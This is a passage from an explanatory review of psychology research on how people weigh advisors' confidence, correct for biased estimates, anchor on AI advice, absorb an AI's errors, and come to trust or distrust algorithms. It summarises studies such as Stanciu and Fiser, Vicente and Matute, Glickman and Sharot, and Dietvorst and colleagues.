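Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, explain the task with two classmates. Anna and Emma both scored 70% on the last maths test. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says she is 70% sure. Anna looks like the person to ask. But after the last test, Anna thought she had got everything right, while Emma guessed that she had scored 60%. A sensible classmate would correct each claim by the gap in the record:

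corrected confidence = stated confidence + (accuracy − average stated confidence)

For Anna this gives 90 + (70 − 100) = 60%, and for Emma 70 + (70 − 60) = 80%, so Emma is the better choice. One test is weak evidence, but the arithmetic is the same with a longer record.

### Two advisors who disagree

Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch two fictional players guess whether an "alien" was in the left or the right picture. Each player moved a slider to show its guess and how sure it was, and then the true location appeared. There were 120 rounds, and after every 30 the screen showed how many guesses each player had got right and how confident each had been on average.

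Participants then made 60 bets of their own without seeing any pictures. They had only the two players' answers, which always conflicted, and each player's confidence. They didn't learn how they had done until the end.

Each participant did this twice, with different pairs of advisors. The results are easiest to read as head starts. If an advisor deserves a 15-point head start, a participant should follow it even when its stated confidence is up to 15 points lower than the other advisor's.

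| Pair | Who deserves the head start | Deserved | Given | Chose that advisor as a future partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, one more accurate | The more accurate one | 15 | 13 | 90% |
| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one underconfident | The underconfident one | 15 | −4 | 23% |
| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one overconfident | The calibrated one | 15 | 0 | 40% |

Participants made almost exactly the right correction when the advisors differed in accuracy. When the advisors differed only in how confident they sounded, participants made no correction or a small one in the wrong direction, and 77% preferred the calibrated advisor to an equally accurate but underconfident one. In terms of the formula, they added the accuracy but didn't subtract the average confidence, although the summary screens had shown them both. The record was also long enough, since a 15-point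 gap at these accuracy levels takes at most about 65 answers to detect by the formula used earlier.

The mistake can lead a participant to bet on the less likely answer. Suppose the calibrated advisor is 75% sure of "left" and the underconfident one is 70% sure of "right", which really means 85%. If their errors are independent, "right" is correct 65% of the time, but a participant who takes both figures at face value bets on "left". Correcting and not correcting led to different choices on about a third of the bets.

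She would also be about 75% sure of her bet, which has a 35% chance of being right. Participants' confidence followed that of the advisor they sided with and did not depend on the other advisor's. Stanciu and Fiser caution that some participants may have been reporting their confidence in the advisor instead of in the answer.

They read the results as a sign that calibration mattered a little, since the more confident advisor had extra influence when it was calibrated but not when it was overconfident. This reading is tentative because participants with the overconfident advisor varied widely in both directions, and neither their attentiveness nor their estimates of the advisors' accuracy explained why. The slider also had verbal labels ("I don't know", "Definitely left") and no numbers, so people may have interpreted the same position differently.

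*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports experiments in which the evidence was clear but the advisor sounded unsure. Participants often became less confident even though the advisor agreed with them, especially when they had been much more confident than an advisor described as an expert. Agreement from an underconfident assistant with a good record should instead make a user more sure.

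A user who consults two assistants can avoid the problem by writing down the corrected figure for each before comparing them. If an assistant whose "90%" means 75% gives one answer, and a calibrated assistant gives the opposite answer at 80%, the second answer is more likely to be right, but its probability is only 57%. At face value, the first answer would have looked 69% likely. Because the corrected figures leave the question nearly open, she should look it up.

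### Reputation and influence

People notice when a confident source turns out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this with testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later had participants choose between two opposing witnesses, and again neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. This judgement seems fairly sophisticated, as *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults marked down badly calibrated informants, while children of five and six used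 confidence and accuracy separately but not the match between them.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found what looks like the opposite. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisors who stated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. Both predicted the same direction for each stock, so they were right equally often, but one was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and two thirds said they would rather hire that one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Many also thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and in the last experiment the advisors' confidence affected how many correct predictions students believed each had made.

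The overconfident advisor's record did look better stock by stock. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that this advisor added 15 points to the other's confidence, and that both were right on 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident advisor was therefore closer to the truth on 18 stocks and further from it on six. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and the advisors say 65% and 80%. The 80% forecast will be closer to the outcome about two times in three, but its misses are larger, so someone who counts how often each forecast is closer will choose the one with the higher average squared error (0.25 against 0.23).

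*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation made high certainty reasonable. Advisors could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one prediction to the next. It is reasonable to see varied confidence as a sign of expertise, since confidence that never varies doesn't help people tell which predictions are more likely to be right.

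All of these are opinions about an advisor. Sah and colleagues also measured what people did with the advice. They had 184 people, mostly students, estimate the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got help from one fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time by 20 to 40 pounds, and stated a confidence of about 95% or about 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each one. Afterwards they rated the advisor's credibility on a five-point scale:

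| Advisor's record | 95% confident | 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

The advisor who was confident and wrong got the worst ratings, just as in the witness studies. But the weight of advice depended on accuracy, averaging 0.84 for the accurate advisors and 0.54 for the inaccurate ones. Neither confidence nor the match between confidence and accuracy made a significant difference. The pattern was the same in the first five photographs and in the last five, when the advisor stated no confidence and participants got no feedback.

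This is weaker evidence against recalibration than it seems. As Stanciu and Fiser note, each advisor was always right or always wrong during the scored photographs, so its stated confidence didn't help participants judge its answers. The estimates were arguably more sensible than the ratings. Sah and colleagues also ignored the direction of each revision, so a participant who had learned to move away from a bad advisor's figure would count as having followed it. This may explain part of the 0.54.

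A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied participants' access to feedback. When feedback was free, accuracy again determined how much weight they gave the advice. Without feedback, they gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, regardless of accuracy. A third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, half the maximum they could earn per photograph. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Users of an overconfident advisor are therefore less likely to buy the feedback that would reveal its overconfidence.

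### Estimates from a source known to lean one way

People do better when the advisor's bias is in a numerical estimate and they know the direction of the bias. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked students to judge the value of hypothetical used cars. For most cars, students saw an estimate from someone who had inspected the car, often with its "blue book" value, a standard price for the make, age and mileage. The inspector was an amateur or an expert mechanic, and was independent, a friend of the buyer (and so might estimate low) or a friend of the seller (and so might estimate high).

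Students could have allowed for the friendship in several ways. They might have worked out a price as if everyone were neutral and then adjusted it, in which case the inspector's expertise wouldn't change the size of the adjustment. They might have averaged in the friendship as one more piece of information, which would matter less when the inspector was an expert whose estimate carried more weight. Or they might have corrected the friend's estimate before averaging it with everything else, in which case the friendship should matter more for an expert, because the corrected estimate gets more weight.

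Across five experiments, students' judgements fitted the last account. Likewise, a careful user of an assistant whose estimates tend to err in one direction should correct the figure, then decide how much weight to give it.

When 70 of the students judged a fair price, their answers implied that they treated a $500 estimate from an independent inspector as $502, one from the buyer's friend as $538, and one from the seller's friend as $459. They also gave biased experts less weight. Relative to a weight of 1 for the blue book value, an independent expert had a weight of 4.33 and an expert who was the seller's friend had a weight of 2.77.

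Birnbaum and Stegner's fitted values let us separate the two adjustments. For a car with a blue book value of $550 that an expert values at $700, their model predicts that students will judge the car to be worth about $660 if the expert is independent and $619 if the expert is the seller's friend. If students corrected the friend's estimate for bias but gave it as much weight as the independent expert's, the predicted judgement would be $628. So about $32 of the $41 difference comes from correcting the estimate, and about $9 from trusting the source less.

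Some loss of trust is reasonable here. Students know which way a friend of the buyer or seller leans but not by how much, so the corrected estimate is less certain than an independent one. For an amateur, whose ordinary errors are already large, the extra uncertainty should hardly matter. Students gave amateurs who were friends of the buyer or seller slightly more weight than independent amateurs.

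Students corrected less for an advisor's bias when it favored their own side. In the last experiment, 60 of them judged the same cars as a neutral assessor, as the buyer's agent and as the seller's agent. As neutral assessors they took about $35 off an estimate from the seller's friend, but as the seller's agent they took off only about $15. A manager who hopes that a project will be quick may likewise correct too little for an AI assistant whose time estimates tend to be too short.

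The cars were imaginary, so nobody can say whether $35 was enough. An experiment in which the right answer was known suggests that people usually correct too little. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisors. Participants earned more for accurate guesses, while advisors with a conflict of interest earned more when participants guessed high, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). Participants discounted the biased advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure also made matters worse, because advisors who had disclosed the conflict felt freer to exaggerate.

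### Why correction worked with one AI

Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment judged whether a single AI's answer was right and got feedback after every judgement. Stanciu and Fiser's participants chose between two advisors and got feedback only before they started betting. Any of these differences might explain why one group corrected for miscalibrated confidence and the other didn't.

Researchers have tested the role of feedback most directly. Sah and colleagues randomly assigned people to get feedback free, for a price or not at all, and this determined whether an advisor's accuracy or its confidence influenced them more. That result shows that people need a track record, but not that they need continuing feedback while they use it. Stanciu and Fiser's participants corrected almost perfectly for a difference in accuracy during 60 bets without feedback, and the accurate advisors in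 the weight-guessing experiment kept their influence after feedback stopped. So the lack of feedback during the bets can't be the whole explanation.

Feedback on one's own decisions may still teach something that watching doesn't. The participants with the overconfident AI acted on its confidence, missed out on a cent when they were wrong, and adjusted. Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched other players for 120 rounds and had little to decide until the betting began. Showing half of them the result of each bet would test this, but the study had no such group.

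Neither team varied the number of advisors. The number probably matters, because a user with one AI needs only a cutoff. Participants could do well by learning to believe the overconfident AI only when its stated confidence was above roughly 75%, without knowing how often it was right when it said 80%. A cutoff doesn't help when one advisor says 75% and another says 70% for the opposite answer. The user then has to convert both figures to the same scale and compare them on every bet. People can still partly correct for bias with several advisors. In the moving-dots experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants had seven advisors and rescaled their confidence, but by too little.

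Choosing an advisor may also differ from judging an answer, because a preference for one advisor is a single overall opinion that can rest on honesty, modesty or tone as well as accuracy. Stanciu and Fiser suggest that people may use calibration to form such an opinion instead of correcting each answer, particularly when advisors compete for influence. Their data are inconclusive, since participants weighted both advisors' confidence about equally when they bet.

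*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It compared AI advisors that matched participants' values in the decisions they recommended with advisors that matched them in their reasoning. After reading the advice, participants chose the advisor with matching reasoning 10.1% more often than the one with matching decisions. That preference weakened by 9.7% when they selected advisors for new tasks. So people's preferences among AI advisors change with the kind of choice they face, but nobody has run the equivalent comparison for miscalibrated confidence.

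The size of the bias could also matter. Sah and colleagues suggest that Price and Stone's overconfident advisor, only 15 points above the other, may not have been overconfident enough for students to notice. The advisors in Sah and colleagues' own study differed by 65 points. Stanciu and Fiser, whose advisors differed by 15 points, call for a replication with larger gaps. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the overconfident AI's errors were easy to notice because almost none of its "60%" answers were right.

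How people learn about a bias may also affect how they correct for it. Birnbaum and Stegner's students never saw a track record, but they could infer which way to adjust a dollar figure from a description of who was friends with whom. The people who learned that their city-photo AI was overconfident mainly trusted it less in general. Knowing that an advisor is a friend of the seller implies a correction to the estimate itself, while knowing that an AI is overconfident doesn't show people what to do with an answer like "Chicago, 80%". The neutral wording suggested earlier, which gives the accuracy behind a stated confidence, would show them how to adjust it.

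## Anchoring on advice and absorbing its errors

A user who knows the right correction for an assistant's answers can still adjust too little, because seeing the uncorrected figure may pull her judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring. Over many answers, she can also absorb the assistant's errors and make them when judging on her own.

### What counts as anchoring

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) explains anchoring with an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error.

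An AI assistant's answer usually carries information, so people are sensible to move toward it. To show anchoring, researchers can give people an answer that is worthless and tell them so, in which case any movement toward it is evidence of anchoring. Otherwise, researchers have to work out how far the answer should have moved people, given what they knew about its source, and show that people moved further.

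Collins argues that two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which set out to study anchoring on AI, did not do so. In the first, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI's predictions. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples to match. On the next 36 examples, the AI was right 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions.

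If a worker believed the researchers' claim that the AI was 85% accurate, she had good reason to follow it. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own and her errors are independent of the AI's. When the two disagree, an AI with 85% accuracy is right 79% of the time, so she should switch. At its real accuracy of 58%, the AI is right in only 48% of disagreements, and switching gains her nothing. Workers who adopted the AI's errors were acting on false information, and Collins is reluctant to call that a bias.

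Rastogi and colleagues gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds per prediction. Those with 25 seconds rejected the AI's reversed predictions more often, which the researchers took as a sign that time reduces anchoring. Collins points out that the difference barely reached significance and that the experiment recorded only whether people disagreed with the AI. Some workers may have started from its answer and adjusted too little, while others may have deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Extra time would help both groups, so the disagreement rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

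In the second experiment, the AI was about 60% accurate, but workers were again told it was 85% accurate. People working alone did better than people with the AI on the cases it got wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues attributed to anchoring. But people with the AI did much better on the cases it got right, and anyone who gives the AI any weight will show both differences. The researchers also tried several ways of allotting time. Whenever one made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions, it also made them less likely to follow right ones, as happens when people down-weight all of an advisor's advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

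Collins's objection holds for these experiments, but it doesn't show that people never anchor on an AI. When people believe a false accuracy figure, strong anchoring on the AI's answer looks the same as a reasonable response to the figure.

### Advice that people know to be useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four advice-taking experiments in which participants systematically moved toward advice that had been introduced to them as useless. Schultze's 2010 dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, had already reported that people who give competent advisors a lot of weight still can't fully discount useless ones.

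A participant might deliberately move toward "useless" advice because she doubts the description or thinks that even a poor advisor must know something. Such a deliberate shift isn't anchoring, so Schultze and colleagues controlled for intentional use of the advice and still found movement toward it. For example, if someone means to give the advice a weight of 0.05 but her estimate reflects a weight of 0.15, only the remaining 0.10 can be anchoring.

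They also found that this unintended movement toward the advice did not depend on the advice's quality, so it can help or harm. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the weight of advice in every case. Without it, the average weight would be 0.29 instead of 0.39, even further below the 0.5 that an equally accurate advisor deserves. When the advice is useless, the extra 0.1 only adds error. Collins similarly argues that when AI systems outperform their users, the anchor is more often too weak than too strong.

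When a user corrects for an assistant's bias, anchoring still pulls her toward the uncorrected figure. Suppose she expects a job to take 80 days, and an assistant whose estimates are always 10 days too short estimates 60. She corrects this to 70 and averages it with her own estimate to get 75. If seeing "60" then moves her a tenth of the way toward it, she ends at 73.5 and has undone part of her correction without noticing.

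Anchoring may help explain why participants in the coin-jar experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore subtracted too little from the advice, although they knew that the advisors gained from high guesses. But participants knew only the direction of the bias, not its size, and disclosure made the advisors exaggerate more. If advisors normally add $4 and participants learn to subtract $4, their guesses are right on average. If disclosure leads advisors to add $8, subtracting $4 leaves the guesses $4 too high, even without anchoring. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to tell participants the average exaggeration and see whether their guesses were still too high.

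A user with a log of an assistant's estimates is better placed than those participants. She knows the size of the bias, and a note beside the answer warning that the estimates run high does not increase it.

### Errors that stay after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors when they no longer see its answers. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and classified each sample as positive or negative for an invented disease based on which colour was in the majority. Some of them saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI above each image. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to start trusting it.

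In the first experiment, which had 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI. People who had used the AI got 35% of the critical samples wrong while they had it and 18% afterwards. People who never had it got 6% and then 5% wrong. The last part also contained five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the instructions gave no answer. Former users of the AI classified 2.9 of the five in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

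In the third experiment, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples while using it and on 33% when they then worked alone. Those who started alone made errors on 7%, which rose to 37% when they used the AI. Vicente and Matute had expected practice without the AI to protect people from its errors, but it did not. Noticing that something was wrong did not protect them either, since 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the recommendations.

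By the stricter test, people relied on the AI too much. Someone who examined a critical sample alone was right about 94% of the time, and the AI was right on 83% of samples overall. If their errors are independent, a participant who disagrees with the AI is about three times as likely to be right as the AI is. But a coloured label is much quicker to read than 2,500 cells, so people may have copied the AI partly to save effort.

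Following the AI to save effort can't explain the errors people made after its labels disappeared. Vicente and Matute suggest that people either needed time to start paying attention again or had learned from the AI a new boundary between positive and negative samples. The second explanation fits the errors better. Inattentive people should also have misclassified the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, but former users of the AI got only 1% to 2% of those wrong. They also leaned towards one answer on evenly balanced samples, which is consistent with a shifted boundary.

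Participants varied widely around the average. In the third experiment, the later error rate had a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some participants adopted most of the AI's error and others almost none.

### What a warning can do

In a follow-up, Vicente and Matute (2026) tried telling people in advance that the AI could be wrong (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*). In the first of three experiments, students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, online participants read either a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, or no warning. The table gives errors on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

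| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

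In every experiment, people who had read about the AI's errors made a third to two thirds fewer of those errors afterwards. But the evidence for each comparison is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the warned and unwarned groups differed significantly only during the second half of the work with the AI, and in the third they did not differ significantly at any stage. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning protected people in the third experiment. Their reason is that the unwarned group later made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. This is weak support, because a group whose errors fall between two others can differ significantly from neither. The second experiment, where the warning had a clear effect overall, is the best evidence that it works.

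A general warning about errors also does not help people find them. In the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy came closest, estimating 22% when the true figure was 17%, yet they copied its errors most. They knew roughly how often it was wrong, but not that its errors fell on one recognisable kind of sample. A warning such as "this AI gets the nearly balanced samples wrong" would have helped them see when to look for themselves, but no group received one.

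The general warning did not hurt participants' performance in this task because they could classify almost every sample without help. In the city-photo experiments, people who learned that their AI was overconfident also rejected more of its right answers.

### Drift in a user's own first answers

People's judgement can move toward an AI's even when they always commit to an answer before they see its advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this with pictures that each contained 12 faces and appeared for half a second. Participants judged whether the faces in each picture were on average more sad or more happy, and exactly half of the pictures were more sad.

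The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on their 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new pictures as "more sad". People's answers were noisy, so the network could predict them better by favouring the more common answer, which turned a slight bias into a strong one.

New participants judged 150 pictures alone and then 300 more with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When judging alone, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last of six blocks with the network, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time, a shift about three quarters as large as the network's own bias.

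Glickman and Sharot showed answers from the network or from human participants to other groups of 50 people, and labelled the source of these answers truthfully or falsely.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "More sad" in first answers, first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
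| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

The label had a larger effect than the source on whether people changed an answer on the spot, but drift depended on both. People who thought that human answers came from an AI drifted to answering "more sad" about 55% of the time, the same rate as in those human answers.

Glickman and Sharot point out that it is not unreasonable to drift toward a source one believes is better than oneself. Participants had heard that the AI was trained for the task. They went wrong because the AI was biased and nothing they saw showed it.

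In a second set of experiments, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving right, set how much weight an algorithm's answer should get, and only then saw that answer. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one was erratic, with the same average error as the biased one but no tendency to guess too high or too low. After 30 rounds with the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 before. When 50 other people worked with it for five blocks, their estimates averaged 5 points too high, and this bias grew by about a point per block. The correct algorithm made people more accurate, and the erratic one did not bias them.

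Participants said that the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but relative to where they started, the two had influenced them equally. A user is therefore likely to be less aware of what she has picked up from a biased assistant than of what she has learned from a good one.

Passive viewing can have a similar effect. Glickman and Sharot showed 100 people either abstract patterns or pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. People who saw the pictures then chose white men more often when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, and people who saw the patterns did not.

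### Borrowed confidence

Users also pick up an AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and said how sure they were each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated 80% confidence on average, so it was well calibrated. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

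The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's narrowed while they worked with it, then widened afterwards but stayed smaller than at the start. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less sure, and some who started out less confident became more sure, so the AI did not simply make everyone more confident. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised participants, worked with them as an equal, or made the decisions while they watched.

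Every participant had an AI in the middle stage, so there was no comparison group for how confidence changes with practice alone. People who start out extremely sure or unsure often move toward the middle anyway. But practice wouldn't explain why the gap shrank when the AI appeared.

Participants' accuracy did not change, but their confidence did, and this made calibration worse for three quarters of them. These participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its 80% confidence took them further from their own 64% accuracy. At the start, people who were better at the task were slightly more confident than the rest. That relationship disappeared while they worked with the AI and was still absent afterward.

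When a user disagrees with this AI and their errors are independent, the AI is right 69% of the time, so she should usually switch to its answer. But if she has come to feel 80% sure of her own predictions too, she will think the two of them are equally likely to be right. Consistent with this, participants with poorer calibration rejected correct advice more often when the AI advised them, and their final decisions were less accurate.

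Feedback weakened the effect for the half of participants who learned after each prediction whether it was right. Their confidence still moved toward the AI's while the AI was present, but in the last 40 predictions the gap between the two was no longer significantly smaller than at the start.

### When absorbing advice helps

A user who picks up an advisor's habits of judgement benefits if the advisor's judgement is better than hers. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, measured this in three experiments with human advice, using the first estimates people made on later questions.

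In the first, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten questions alone, they answered 20 more, either alone or with estimates from earlier participants to help them revise. Without advice, the average error of their initial estimates was 65% of the true distance at the start and 70% later. With a different advisor for each question, it fell from 66% to 46%, and with the same advisor throughout, it fell from 60% to 49%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. By the end, the final estimates of people with advice were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of people without it. Only about 5 of those points came from revising toward the advice on each question. The rest came from more accurate initial estimates.

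Schultze and colleagues think that people use the advice as a frame of reference, so someone whose distance estimates are repeatedly longer than the advisor's starts to guess shorter. Glickman and Sharot's participants may have done the same with the sad faces, but using a biased source as their reference.

Bad advice did surprisingly little damage. In the second experiment, 132 students guessed the weights of household objects with advice from the best, middle or worst of 61 earlier participants. They knew which advisor they had. Their first estimates were off by an average of 199% without advice, 84% with the best advisor, 120% with the middle one and 235% with the worst. The error with the worst advisor was not significantly larger than the error without advice. The third experiment, again on distances, compared advice from the best and worst of 76 people. The best advisor improved first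 estimates whether or not participants knew how good the advisor was, and the worst made no significant difference.

The second experiment could easily have missed some harm, because it had only about 33 people in each group and their errors varied so widely that a loss of 36 points could not have been distinguished from chance. The type of error probably matters more than the group size. The worst advisors were wildly wrong, and people know that a dustpan weighs less than a suitcase. The fictitious AI in the tissue experiments was right five times out of six and wrong on samples that were close to balanced. The network that judged faces was off by 15 points on pictures that people saw for half a second. A plausible advisor with a small, regular error is harder to recognise as bad, and current assistants are much more like that than like the worst of 76 students.

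In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 people predicted, in steps of 10%, how likely criminal defendants were to break their release terms if freed before trial. Some always saw an algorithm's prediction after making their own. Their final predictions were better than those of people who worked alone, but their first predictions came to resemble the algorithm's while becoming only slightly more accurate.

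The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%, because its training penalised large errors heavily and so discouraged extreme answers. People working alone predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. People who always saw the algorithm's prediction almost stopped predicting 0%, and so lost a skill that the algorithm lacked. People who saw its prediction in only about a third of cases, where a second algorithm judged it likely to help, predicted 0% as often as people working alone.

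### Losing the standard of comparison

A user who doesn't see outcomes can detect an assistant's bias only by comparing its answers with her own. As her judgement moves toward the assistant's, the difference shrinks and the bias becomes harder to detect.

In the third tissue experiment, people who had not yet used the AI would have disagreed with it on 93% of the samples it always got wrong, compared with 67% for former users. If the AI had been switched back on, a quarter of the errors former users used to notice would have looked correct to them.

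The face experiment allows a rougher estimate. At the start, the network answered "more sad" about 15 percentage points more often than participants did. By the earlier formula for detecting gaps, a participant who used her own rate as the standard would need about 63 pictures to notice this difference. By the last block, participants had moved toward the unchanged network and the difference was 4 points, which would take about 950 pictures to notice.

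Drift in a user's own estimates also spoils an otherwise exact correction. Suppose she knows that the dot algorithm overestimates by 25 points and subtracts 25 from each of its answers. If her estimates have risen by 5 points and she averages the two, the result is still 2.5 points too high. She can't detect this from her record of the algorithm's errors, because the remaining error comes from her own estimates.

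Writing down an answer before looking at the assistant's is otherwise good practice, but it does not prevent this drift. Participants in the face and dot experiments did so every time, and their first answers still drifted. Outcomes do help, because they don't change when the user's judgement does, so a log that scores her first answers as well as the assistant's will show both biases. For judgements that have no outcome, she can keep answers from before she began to use the assistant. A manager who rates job applications could save 40 that she rated alone and rate them again every few months without looking at the old scores. If the new ratings are closer to the assistant's than the old ones were, she has drifted toward it, but she would need a better source than either of them to know whether that was an improvement. A colleague who has never used the assistant can also serve as a comparison,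 if one can still be found.

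## Trusting algorithms too little or too much

People bring a general attitude toward algorithms to a new assistant before they know its record. Some give an answer less weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm aversion), and others give it more weight for the same reason (algorithm appreciation). The best-known experiments on these attitudes seem to contradict each other. Either attitude affects how long a user keeps consulting an assistant, and so how much she can learn about its errors.

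### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as business school admissions officers. Participants predicted the class percentiles of real past students from facts such as test scores and interview quality, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. In a practice stage of 15 students, some participants made forecasts and learned the right answers, some saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, and some did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

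Among people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the people missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. The result also held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in a task about airline passengers where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

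Participants also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles. The bonuses show how often each one really did.

| What participants had seen | Believed share for the model | Believed share for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts had the most accurate opinion of it. By the Bayesian rule used earlier, someone who starts at 47% and gives that guess the weight of eight or nine observed forecasts should be at about 28% after 15 forecasts like these. So this group didn't overreact when they lowered their opinion of the model. Their mistake was to keep overestimating themselves, which made the model look worse by comparison.

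This doesn't explain the people who saw both the model's results and their own. They rated the model above themselves and mostly bet on themselves anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the two also chose the human, so the model had to look clearly better before most people would choose it. In the larger airline experiment, people who saw both overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.4, but correctly estimated their own at about 8.3.

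People may also dislike small, regular errors more than their size justifies. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 people and found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by two feels like a bigger change than going from off by 10 to off by 12, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*. People therefore prefer a forecaster with some chance of being almost exactly right, even if that forecaster is worse on average. As the researchers made outcomes less predictable, participants more often chose their own forecasts over the algorithm's, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy.

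Suppose a user's annoyance at an error is proportional to the square root of its size. An assistant whose time estimates are always 4 days off causes her 2 units of annoyance each time. A colleague who is exactly right half the time and 10 days off the other half has a larger average error (5 days) but causes her only about 1.6 units on average. She would therefore prefer the colleague, even if the assistant's errors were always in the same direction and she could remove them by adjusting each estimate by 4 days.

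People also tend to judge an algorithm against a target instead of against the alternative. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal and stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Better technology won't always solve this, because some outcomes are unpredictable. Dietvorst and Bharti make this point about investing and medicine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*.

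### Permission to adjust

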